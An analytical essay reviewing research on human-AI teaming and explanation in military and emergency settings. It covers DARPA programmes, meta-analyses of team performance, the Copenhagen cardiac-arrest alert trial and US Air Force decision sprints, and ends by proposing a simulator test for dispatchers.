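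Michael Hiatt, the technology chief of the weapons maker Epirus, told a conference in September that people should start in the loop of counter-drone defence and eventually move outside it (Barrett, 2026, *'It's not science fiction'*). He stressed that trust is crucial when a threat leaves only seconds to respond. Epirus sells such defences, and his argument is more about raising trust than calibrating it.

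Much of the current training is more general. Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026) describes a team of about 100 people preparing to teach the whole force basic AI literacy. *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) describes a RAND report that proposes certificates personnel can accumulate. Such courses may help people use office tools, but they can't replace practice with the failures of a specific aircraft.

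ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues against relying so heavily on operators. It regards brittleness and opacity as "upstream design problems, not operator problems", because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Hawley likewise complains that serious testing comes too late to change a design. But better design and better training are not entirely alternatives. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to have more control, and expected this to require new software, displays and training together. Certification would also give trainers the tested account they need of the conditions in which a system is most likely to fail.

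## Why research programmes moved from explanation to teaming

Military agencies fund much of the research on how people work with AI. In the late 2010s, their best-known programme was DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021. By the time it ended, DARPA was also funding work on what machines can learn about their teammates, and in 2023 it selected teams to study whether medics would hand decisions to a system with priorities like their own. XAI's findings partly support the view that DARPA turned to teaming because it had decided against explanation, but the dates do not, since the work on teammates began while XAI was still running.

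### The Explainable AI programme

People wanted machines that could explain themselves long before XAI. MYCIN, a medical advice program from the 1970s, applied stored rules, so it could explain a conclusion by listing the rules it had used. According to the National Academies committee, such explanations improved trust and gave people some insight into the system, but reflected a narrow idea of what people find helpful. By the 2010s the most accurate systems were neural networks, which have no such rules to list.

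Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed the questions users were expected to ask. Some were requests for reasons, such as why the system did one thing and not another. Others were about when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. The XAI programme therefore shared some concerns with teaming research from the start, although it approached them through explanation.

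*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the programme's goal as AI whose decisions end users could understand and appropriately trust. Eleven teams built explainable models and interfaces, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In one, a system makes a recommendation to an analyst, who may have hours to consider it. In the other, an autonomous system explains its actions to an operator.

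Turek's July 2021 DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe three technical approaches. Some teams built models with a structure that people could follow. Others modified neural networks to produce explanations along with their answers. Still others left the original model unchanged and experimented with it from outside to find a simpler model that behaved similarly.

Several of the successes had little to do with operators. Guided zoom corrected a model's mistakes by comparing the evidence behind a classification with evidence from the model's training. It raised accuracy at recognising types of aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9% with no person involved. Another tool helped people find "backdoors", hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model to make it give wrong answers. As of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than automated detectors alone. This work is valuable,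 but it can be done without time pressure.

A medical project shows that understanding an AI system can be very different from doing the job. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked with an AI that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. To teach radiologists how it reached its conclusions, they showed them example images selected by an algorithm. In the user study, the radiologists could predict the AI's conclusion better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. This improvement in their mental model of the system could help them notice when it behaves oddly, but they would still have to decide whether its conclusion was right.

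In all, about 12,700 people took part in XAI's user studies. Researchers supervised only 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through the studies alone, many of them presumably on online labour platforms, and few can have resembled a pilot or a trauma doctor. Turek lists the main findings:

| Finding | What it means for an operator under pressure |
|---|---|
| Users prefer decisions with explanations to decisions alone | Preference is a poor guide to what improves the decision |
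| Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough | Routine cases gain little from them |
| They help more when the AI is wrong, and in unusual cases | The operator has to read them at the right moment |
| The effort of interpreting them can harm performance | The harm is likely to grow as spare capacity shrinks |
| Letting users advise the system raises trust well beyond explanation alone | Influence over the system matters as well as insight into it |

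"DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective" (Gunning, Turek and two colleagues, *Applied AI Letters*, 2021) gives much the same list.

Two of these findings conflict in practice. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases, and an explanation that takes ten seconds to read lets the operator catch two more of those errors. The operator spends 1,000 seconds reading to catch those two errors, or more than eight minutes per error. An analyst may find that acceptable. A dispatcher would want explanations only when the AI was likely to be wrong, but a system that could reliably identify those cases could flag them for human help instead.

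The finding on advice goes furthest beyond explanation. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a self-driving system that could take advice in the form of written rules. A rule might be to slow down near a school. Turek calls advisable systems the "dual" of explainable ones because they take in explanations and change their behaviour. He reports that advice improved safety and trust. People may reasonably trust a system more when they can correct it, provided the correction works. But a general rule given beforehand is different from directability, because it won't stop a car that is about to hit someone in a place the rule doesn't cover.

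### Explanation as one part of a larger agenda

As XAI was ending, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked the National Academies what research human-AI teams would need. According to its National Academies summary, the resulting report has separate chapters on subjects such as team processes, situation awareness, interaction, trust, bias and training. Nine of the report's 57 research objectives are about transparency, and only five of those nine are specifically about explanations.

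Even these five are largely about the person receiving the explanation. The committee wanted to know when an explanation is worth the time and attention it takes, how to adapt it to what the receiver already knows, how to tell operators quickly that a system's behaviour has changed, and whether an explanation makes people treat the system as human. The last of the five is about people explaining their goals and intentions to the machine. The committee thought this might be a better way to instruct AI teammates, but considered it understudied.

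Research programmes did not abandon explanation when they moved to teaming. In its conclusions, the National Academies committee calls transparent, explainable systems a requirement for decision support, "often in time-critical situations". This is compatible with the committee's doubts, described earlier, about long explanations under pressure if most of the explaining happens before or after the task.

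The agenda's breadth is also a weakness. The committee sorted its objectives into periods of up to 5, 10 and 15 years but said it could not fully prioritise them because all were important. Some concepts also need work before anyone can test them. A later review of the National Academies report notes the committee's remark that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear". In the flood search, for example, the helicopter pilot wants the drones out of the way and the drone operator wants them over the water, although both want to save the same people. It is not obvious whether a planner "aligned" with the team should follow either preference.

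The US Navy had 57 objectives, which it considered too many. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming for the U.S. Navy* (Wong, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop at which 23 human-factors scientists, computer scientists and sailors reduced them to five priorities. The first two were better measures of team effectiveness and better test environments, and the third was sharing tasks between people and AI. The longer-term priorities were systems that are aware of their human teammates and development teams that combine several disciplines.

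Explanation is not on that list, but Jason Wong, one of the organisers, still expects sailors to demand that an AI system show how it reached its recommendations and let them examine the data behind them. He concedes that a fast battle may leave no time for such checks. He fears that the operator will then either over-rely on the system or ignore it, both of which he considers unacceptable.

His examples of failed technology suggest another reason for the Navy's interest in teaming. In the early 2010s, many submariners ignored a new visualisation in their combat system. One suspected cause was that their instructors, retired chiefs, had managed without such a "fancy" tool. Another time, operators immediately distrusted a poorly tested AI prototype and still hardly used it two weeks later, after several software fixes. Explaining the prototype's reasoning would not have made it ready for use.

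People who build AI systems have slightly different concerns. In *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective*, Chloë Van Droogenbroeck, Elena Rankova and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people working on digital assistants for cockpits, control towers and airports what difficulties they faced. Human-centred design, mainly how to present information without overwhelming the user, came up 15 times, trust 11, interaction 10 and explainability 8. Some participants questioned whether they wanted a teammate at all. They described their current products as "a clever tool delivering information", not yet a member of the team.

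The comparison found that all 13 of the practitioners' topics had some counterpart in the National Academies report. This agreement is weaker than it sounds because the researchers looked first for identical words, then for increasingly loose resemblances, until every topic had a match. The workshop activities also lasted only 25 minutes, began with a talk on human-AI teaming and included a contest to list the most challenges. The disagreements are more informative. Practitioners wanted rules on recording operators' data and plans for when the AI stops working, and they found less on either in the report than they needed.

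### Teaching a machine what its teammates believe

An explanation passes information from the machine to the person. DARPA's Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) programme worked mainly on how the machine can understand the person. DARPA's *ASIST* gives the aim as agents that can infer their human partners' goals and knowledge, predict what they will need and offer suitable help. People do this using theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes and to predict from it what they will do.

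Psychologists test this ability in children with a story about two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. A child who expects Sally to look in the basket understands that Sally has a false belief. ASIST gave software a similar problem.

*Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 64 teams of three people searched a collapsed building in *Minecraft*. Each team played two 15-minute missions. A medic could rescue an ordinary victim alone, for 10 points. A critical victim was worth 50 points, but all three players first had to gather to wake the victim. Each player's map left out different parts of the building, so the players had to share what they knew.

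They could also mark rooms with numbered blocks, but the researchers deliberately gave them conflicting keys. For two players, block 1 meant "no victim here" and block 2 meant an ordinary victim, while the third player's key reversed these meanings. The third player might therefore search rooms that a teammate had marked as empty and walk past rooms with victims.

To help, an agent has to get from what a player does to what that player believes. Suppose the players are Red, Green and Blue, and the agent already knows that Red has one of the two matching keys. The reversed key must belong to Green or Blue, with equal probability. Red leaves block 1 outside an empty room, and Green goes in. If someone who reads the block as "victim" enters 80% of the time, and someone who reads it as "no victim" enters 20% of the time, the odds that Green has the reversed key rise from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, or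 a probability of 0.8. The agent can then predict what Green will do at the next room with the same mark:

probability of entering = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Finally, it has to decide whether correcting Green is worth an interruption. The figures are invented, and Green may learn from the empty room without help, but ASIST needed these same steps from action to belief to prediction to advice.

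Six research groups used quite different methods to build agents. The researchers tested the agents on 24 missions held back from their training and compared them with two or three human observers.

| What the agent or observer had to work out | When | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The team's final score | After 4, 9 and 14 minutes | No useful accuracy |
| Which map each player had | Three times per mission | Right 1 time in 6 |
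| Which key each player had | Three times per mission | Right 1 time in 3 |
| Whether a player would enter a room that someone with a conflicting key had marked | At each such room | A random choice between yes and no |

Agents beat guessing in nearly all cases, but the human observers did better on average than every agent on all four tests. Averaged over the tests, people beat guessing by 0.47 and agents by 0.35, on measures with a maximum of 1. The agents came closest to the human observers on the maps and on the final score, which gets easier to predict as the mission nears its end. They were further behind on the reversed keys and on the actions that followed from them.

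A teammate could help most by correcting those false beliefs. An agent may be able to predict a low score without being able to identify what the team needs to be told. The comparison with human observers isn't quite fair, because they watched video and heard the players talk, while the agents worked mainly from a log of game events. Even so, an agent would need to infer beliefs from ordinary behaviour, since real colleagues don't announce which of their assumptions are false.

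ASIST's third experiment allowed the agents to give advice. *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,067 messages from 232 missions, or about nine per mission. The messages ranged from stating how many minutes were left to suggesting that Blue needed help with a critical victim.

Teams advised by one agent scored higher when more of its messages were about sharing information (a correlation of 0.54). With another agent, teams scored higher when more of the messages reminded players what their roles could do (0.68). For some agents, scores were lower when more of the messages were encouragement. The most common motivational message was "Keep going! Do your best teamwork", and Bendell and colleagues suspect that it distracted or annoyed people. One agent's messages about using markers were associated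 with less use of markers.

These results cannot establish Bendell and colleagues' conclusion that artificial teammates can improve a team's performance, because the analysis includes no teams without an adviser. Its significance levels also imply only about 14 teams per agent, and the researchers deliberately used a lenient standard because they were exploring. Causation could also run the other way, if an agent sent more reminders about markers to teams that were neglecting them. Because the researchers measured each kind of message as a share of the total, a larger share of encouragement meant a smaller share of other messages.

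*Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, another analysis of human teams with AI advisers, suggests that less experienced or weaker teams may gain the most. It also found that stronger teams had a higher opinion of their adviser. If both are true, the teams that need help most will also be the ones least inclined to accept it.

The programme's most lasting product may be its data. Arizona State University's *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024) reports that its researchers recorded 1,160 games over four years and calls the collection the largest public dataset on human-AI teams. Other researchers can now test newer agents on the same missions. The language models of 2026 would probably interpret the players' conversation far better than the agents of 2021 did. Researchers could use the recorded games to test what those models infer, but not how players would have responded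 to their advice.

### A decision-maker with the medic's own priorities

Even a teammate with a perfect theory of mind needs a way to choose when every option is bad. For example, a medic may have time to treat only one of two soldiers with comparable wounds, one of whom is from the medic's own unit. Turek's 2021 slides had already moved from explanation to cases like this, and to the problem of how to evaluate decisions that have no right answer.

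He drew a comparison with medical imaging. Several radiologists will draw slightly different outlines around the same tumour, and a researcher can measure how well a program's outline fits the experts' range without declaring any one of them correct. A researcher could compare decisions in the same way. Suppose a medic scores 0.2 for how much weight they give to a patient's blame for the incident and 0.7 for how much they favour their own unit. A system that scores 0.3 and 0.6 is at a distance of 0.14 from the medic, much closer than one that scores 0.9 and 0.1, which is at 0.92. DARPA's planned method applied the same idea to whole patterns of answers.

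DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) programme put this into practice. DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work* (2023) announced two phases, the first covering small military units in remote places and the second covering mass casualties. Some contractors worked on measuring the attributes behind people's decisions.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, an undated set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, gives the most detailed results. The analysis covers 64 American military medical staff, mostly combat medics. They answered questions that measured four attributes: how much they considered patients' moral responsibility, how far they favoured their own unit, how much they protected themselves, and whether they would search for more casualties or stay with those they had found. They then saw decisions by AI systems that matched them closely or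 poorly, and by an unadjusted baseline AI.

Participants trusted a decision-maker more when its choices resembled their own, but the correlation was weak (about 0.22), so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. They showed a much clearer preference when choosing which system to delegate to, picking the aligned system over the baseline 85% of the time. They had to pick one, however, so this does not show whether they would have delegated a real casualty's care to either system.

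Treating similarity as a reason to trust is also a problem. In Lee and See's terms, it works mainly by analogy, with the medic relying on the system because it thinks as they do. But the system may well share the medic's errors, and if the two agree about everything, neither can catch the other's mistakes. The system could also copy priorities that a medic should not have. The First Geneva Convention (1949) allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so a system that copied a medic's preference for their own unit over more urgent cases would copy a breach of the convention. ITM's questions are easier to defend for comparable injuries, where urgency does not determine who is treated first.

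British researchers used ITM's methods in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026), an announcement by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, participants first worked through desktop scenarios and virtual-reality emergencies that revealed their priorities. An AI system then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched theirs or did not. Participants reviewed the medic's responses and decided whether they would delegate to it, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

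Hiding the AI was sensible because some people dislike the idea of a machine deciding who gets treatment and others are impressed by it, and either reaction could obscure the effect of shared priorities. But because the AI was hidden, the trials cannot show how medics would behave in practice, when they would know they were dealing with software. To find out, researchers would have to tell half of the participants about the AI and compare all four combinations of matched or mismatched priorities and known or hidden AI.

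The March 2026 announcement contains no results, and Dstl does not appear to have published any since. According to the announcement, greater confidence in delegating could let medics treat larger groups more quickly. Faster treatment would be a strong argument for ITM's approach, but medics' willingness to delegate does not show that treatment would be faster. If the aligned system is slower or worse at medicine than the medic, delegating could leave patients worse off.

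### How much of a shift it was

Researchers were interested in teaming before XAI began, so it is hard to argue that they turned to it because they had seen explanation fail. In 2004, thirteen years before XAI, Klein and colleagues called for automation that could be a "team player". ASIST's agents were already being tested in 2021, so DARPA must have planned that programme well before it had XAI's final results. DARPA also normally closes its programmes after a few years, whether or not they succeed, so the end of XAI is little evidence of what the agency thought of explanation.

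The main change was in who asked the questions. Human-factors researchers had long studied awareness, workload and control, while XAI's technical teams came largely from computer science. The National Academies report brought human-factors questions into planning for AI. Mica Endsley, whose account of situation awareness underlies much of the research on displays, chaired the committee. A committee with that background was likely to recommend more research on people. It may have been right, but its agenda is expert judgement about what to study, not independent evidence that the wider approach works better.

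Funders also have their own reasons to favour teaming. The Navy wants sailors to use the systems it buys, and ITM's central measure is willingness to delegate. Higher trust serves both goals, even where an operator would do better to refuse. An American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics committee that exists to promote human-machine teaming reported in its Aerospace America review that the field continued to move towards the mainstream in defence in 2025. The US Air Force has been running decision sprints to test AI in command work. Both are evidence of interest, but interest alone does not show that crews with AI decide better.

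Research on explanations has continued since XAI ended. Most of the experiments on explanations described earlier date from this period, including the one with the strongest result in favour of explanations, in which circuit-board heatmaps helped factory workers overrule a wrong AI without slowing down. XAI had already listed much of this, reporting that explanations help in hard cases and when the AI is wrong, if people can spare the effort to read them. The later work has added detail on which forms of explanation people can check quickly.

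Researchers have so far tested the parts of the wider agenda less thoroughly than explanation. ASIST showed that software could infer some of what players believed, though not as well as people could, and its advice had mixed associations with teams' results. ITM found that people prefer systems that share their priorities, but this preference doesn't show that those systems decide well. A fairer comparison would give similar crews the same AI and deadline, and vary only whether they received an explanation, a means of correcting the system, or both. The Berkeley work came close to this by comparing advice with explanation, but XAI emphasised the comparison of how much people trusted the car.

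## Measuring whether the team does better

A fair comparison of crews also needs a definition of "better". Suppose that, of every 100 difficult calls, dispatchers alone get 75 right, an AI system alone gets 85 right, and the two together get 80 right. The system has helped the dispatchers, but the service would have made fewer mistakes by always following the system.

### Three standards

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish the standards that such a result can meet.

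| Standard | Met in the example? | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the person alone (human augmentation) | Yes, 80 against 75 | Law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the job to the system |
| Better than the AI alone (AI augmentation) | No, 80 against 85 | The organisation is deciding whether to keep a person involved |
| Better than both (synergy) | No | Either could do the job alone |

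The 80% in the example is the score of the hypothetical operator from the earlier reliance formula who stuck to their own view under pressure. When the AI is much more accurate than the operator, the operator has few AI mistakes to correct and many chances to reject good advice, so the team can easily do better than the operator alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

Average accuracy is not always the right measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that an organisation may reasonably keep people involved if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when average accuracy falls. For urgent work, a fair comparison also requires the same deadline for everyone. A dispatcher who is right 90% of the time after two minutes cannot be fairly compared with a team that is right 88% of the time after twenty seconds.

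### Measures that can improve while the team does not

Satisfaction with an explanation is easy to measure, but people can like one that slows them down, as the *Minecraft* players did. Trust questionnaires usually cover the system as a whole, so they cannot show whether the operator tells good advice from bad.

Teams can get very different results from equally accurate AI systems, so a model's accuracy doesn't by itself show how well a team will do with it. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong used the same interface and the same level of AI accuracy for several tasks.

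| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. People and the AI may also have made different mistakes on the birds, giving each more chances to correct the other. Either way, a buyer could not have predicted from the AI's 73% accuracy which team would beat both of its members.

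### What the pooled experiments found

The 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research on language models. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To combine results scored in different ways, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

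Human-AI teams did better than people alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. However, teams did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Teams outperformed both members when the person was better (g = 0.46) but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). On decision tasks, which supplied about nine in ten of the results, teams did worse than their better member alone (g = −0.27). They seemed to do better than that member on tasks such as writing (g = 0.19), but that gain was not statistically significant by itself.

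Explanations made no significant difference. Compared with the better member alone, teams scored −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give this line of work less emphasis. But they recorded only whether an explanation was present, so they grouped a heatmap over a missing component with a paragraph of argument. Some forms of explanation could easily help and others harm, even if the average effect is near zero.

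Dividing the work looked more promising, though only three experiments had assigned separate parts of a task in advance. In one, by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues (2023), a model classified the images on which it predicted higher confidence for itself than for a person, and left the rest to people. The combination was right 84% of the time, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. This arrangement could suit urgent work because nobody has to weigh the AI's advice on each case, but it depends on the model correctly predicting when a person would do better.

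A newer synthesis found much the same pattern with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers, extract the results and combine them, and plan to keep updating the analysis. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35), although only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison.

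This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That exploratory finding does not show that explanations caused the gains, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a separate test for each factor and did not correct for the number of tests. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors by the agents could affect the results.

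Neither synthesis reports separate results for people working to a deadline, so it is unknown how much of the evidence involves time pressure. The averages may not apply to an operator who has ten seconds to decide. The 2026 analysis also excludes experiments in which researchers only pretended to have a working AI. This makes sense for judging real systems, but it rules out designs like that of the trauma experiment.

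### Alerts for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

Trials of AI with working emergency crews are still scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, September 2026) reviews research on AI in emergency dispatch and still calls for real-world evaluation before routine use. An earlier trial in Copenhagen showed why such evaluation matters. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that analyzed live emergency calls and updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second.

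The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019. When the estimate passed a threshold, a computer randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers who heeded an alert were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. The main analysis covered 654 calls that the model had flagged and a national register later confirmed as cardiac arrests. It excluded cases where someone had started resuscitation before the call.

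| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 min | 1.7 min |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 65% | 62% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. On average, dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, and 22 seconds after a suppressed alert would have appeared. The alerts seem to have changed dispatchers' behaviour very little.

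Yet across all the calls it processed, the model recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. These figures include arrests that the model missed, so they are not comparable with the percentages in the table. Dispatchers did better on the flagged calls than they did overall, perhaps because the signs of an arrest were clearer in them.

Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the analysis. Even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, the gain could have been only 9.5 points. A rough confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the trial rules out a very large benefit but not a modest one.

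False alerts probably explain some of the dispatchers' reluctance, since about 82% of the alerts they saw were wrong. Dispatchers most need to know how often an alert is right when they don't already suspect an arrest. In the two groups combined, the model flagged 54 arrests that dispatchers missed and raised 1,519 false alerts on calls that received less than a full cardiac-arrest response, so only about 3% of its alerts on those calls were right. Following all of those alerts would have meant roughly 28 unnecessary full responses for each extra arrest recognised.

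That might still be worthwhile, because a missed cardiac arrest is usually fatal and following every alert would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%. But a dispatcher who ignored an alert was not obviously unreasonable, and a simple count of ignored alerts would not show this.

In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) suggest that dispatchers did not trust the system, partly because of the false alerts. They add that the system showed neither its confidence nor which words had triggered an alert, so dispatchers could not easily judge whether the alert was right. They based this account on workshops and did not test it experimentally. Two of the trial's investigators co-wrote the paper.

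Blomberg and colleagues think they should have given dispatchers more training. They also note that dispatchers may have learned from earlier alerts and applied those lessons when no alert appeared, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups. A less demanding response to alerts might also have helped, such as the protocol Amann and colleagues describe, in which the dispatcher asks again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and then decides. Asking one more question may be justified even if only 3% of alerts are right, while sending a physician may not be.

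The trial could not show what happens when dispatchers come to depend on the system. Because the trial suppressed about half of the alerts, dispatchers could infer little from not getting one. In routine use, the absence of an alert would suggest that the model had not detected an arrest, and a dispatcher might relax during one of the 15% of arrests that it misses.

### The Air Force's decision sprints

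The US Air Force began its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) in April 2025. Battle managers work with software developers in these sprints to build tools for command decisions. The best-known figures come from the third sprint, in which six industry teams and one Air Force team built tools that propose courses of action, such as a bomber's route and supporting aircraft.

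According to a release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, Colonel John Ohlund said the AI systems produced recommendations up to 90% faster than traditional methods. He said that 97% of the best systems' plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

The figures come with no explanation of who judged the plans, what made a plan viable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. Judges who helped to build a tool, or who saw its polished layout, might have favoured its plans. The comparison is also between the best machines and typical human performance. The best human crew might have done much better than 48%, and the average machine worse than 97%. The reported speeds are hard to reconcile too, since Ohlund also said that the systems took less than a minute, which would be a saving of about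 95% compared with 19 minutes.

More importantly, these figures compare machines with people and do not measure the team's performance. A battle manager still has to read a plan, check it and often repair it before acting. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Such outputs may be very useful, but a measure of the team's speed should include the time the crew takes to turn them into a plan it is prepared to carry out.

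Producing more plans could move the delay to the step where the crew reviews them. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that in the second sprint, machines responded in under ten seconds and created 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Suppose a crew that used to consider one plan now receives 30 and spends 30 seconds on each. Reading them takes 15 minutes, which is most of the 19 minutes the machine was supposed to save. A tool that ranks the plans would shorten the review, but the crew would then be relying on its ranking.

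The Air Force has collected evidence that could answer some of these questions. Researchers in the second sprint gathered data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork, according to a Department of War account. After another sprint, ExecutiveGov reported in September 2026 that the workload data supported the view that air and space crews face the same difficulties. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the sprints at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said a well-designed team can free an operator's mental capacity. Neither account gives workload figures, so it is unclear how much capacity the tools freed or whether operators used it to catch errors.

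In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools from the first three sprints in a larger experiment called MASH. The tools identified objects, matched them with available forces and proposed courses of action. Testing them together is an advance because mistakes can pass from one tool to the next. If each of three tools were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 91% of the time.

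Ohlund said that early trends again showed much faster decisions but that the analysis was "ongoing" (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). The Air Force does not appear to have published full results from DASH or MASH since. The sprints are also meant to develop tools quickly, which a two-week event can do well without being a controlled trial. The published results suggest that machines can draft plans very fast, but not yet that crews using them make better decisions.

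### A minimal test for a high-stress team

The trauma experiment had several features of a good test, but it could not show how a team recovers together from an error. A fuller test could use simulated calls with experienced dispatchers who have trained on the system for as long as they would before real use.

They would handle the same set of calls without the system, with its alerts alone, and with its alerts and the decisive words highlighted. Researchers could also run the system alone on the recordings, with a fixed rule for acting on its alerts. Every condition needs the same deadline, taken from real emergencies. The patient should get worse as time passes, so that people have a reason to hurry.

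The calls should include ordinary calls on which the system is right, arrests that it misses, and false alerts, which test whether dispatchers check its advice. Researchers would also need at least one failure that the dispatchers had not practised. For example, the system could continue to display "no arrest suspected" after it has lost the sound from the call, which would test whether dispatchers notice that the advice has stopped.

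| Measure | How to take it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Type of error | Count missed arrests, refused correct alerts and accepted false alerts separately | Fewer errors of one kind but more of another |
| Awareness | Pause some calls for SAGAT questions about the patient and the system | Right answers from a dispatcher who has lost track of the situation |
| Workload | Time responses to an occasional tone, and ask for a rating afterwards | Good results that leave no capacity for a second emergency |
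| Recovery | Time from the failure to the first correct action, and errors on the next calls | A short failure with lasting effects |

Pauses would interfere with measuring recovery, so researchers need to measure it in separate calls without pauses. They should also decide beforehand how much harm to assign to each type of error, because otherwise they could choose the weights that make the system look best.

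Choosing how many errors to plant is a difficult compromise between statistical power and realism. Suppose researchers want to know whether highlighting raises the share of wrong advice that dispatchers catch from 50% to 70%. By the usual statistical standards, they need about 93 pieces of wrong advice in each condition. If the system is wrong in 5% of calls, they need about 1,860 calls per condition. They could reduce this to 372 by making the system wrong in 25% of calls, but dispatchers would soon learn to watch it more closely than they would at work.

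A better compromise is to keep the realistic error rate and recruit more people. If each dispatcher took 60 calls with three planted errors, each condition would need 31 dispatchers, or somewhat more because one dispatcher's decisions tend to resemble each other. At seven minutes per call, about the average for the arrests in Copenhagen, each person would take seven hours of calls, spread over several sessions. A large dispatch service or several smaller ones could still run such a test.

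Nobody should plant errors in real emergency calls, but a simulator cannot show whether more patients survive. A system that passes in the simulator would still need a field trial like Copenhagen's, but one that also analyzes the cardiac arrests the system misses. The National Academies committee also wants testing to continue throughout a system's life, since software can drift after it enters service. A small set of the planted failures, kept secret from developers and operators, would let a dispatch service repeat the comparison after each major update.
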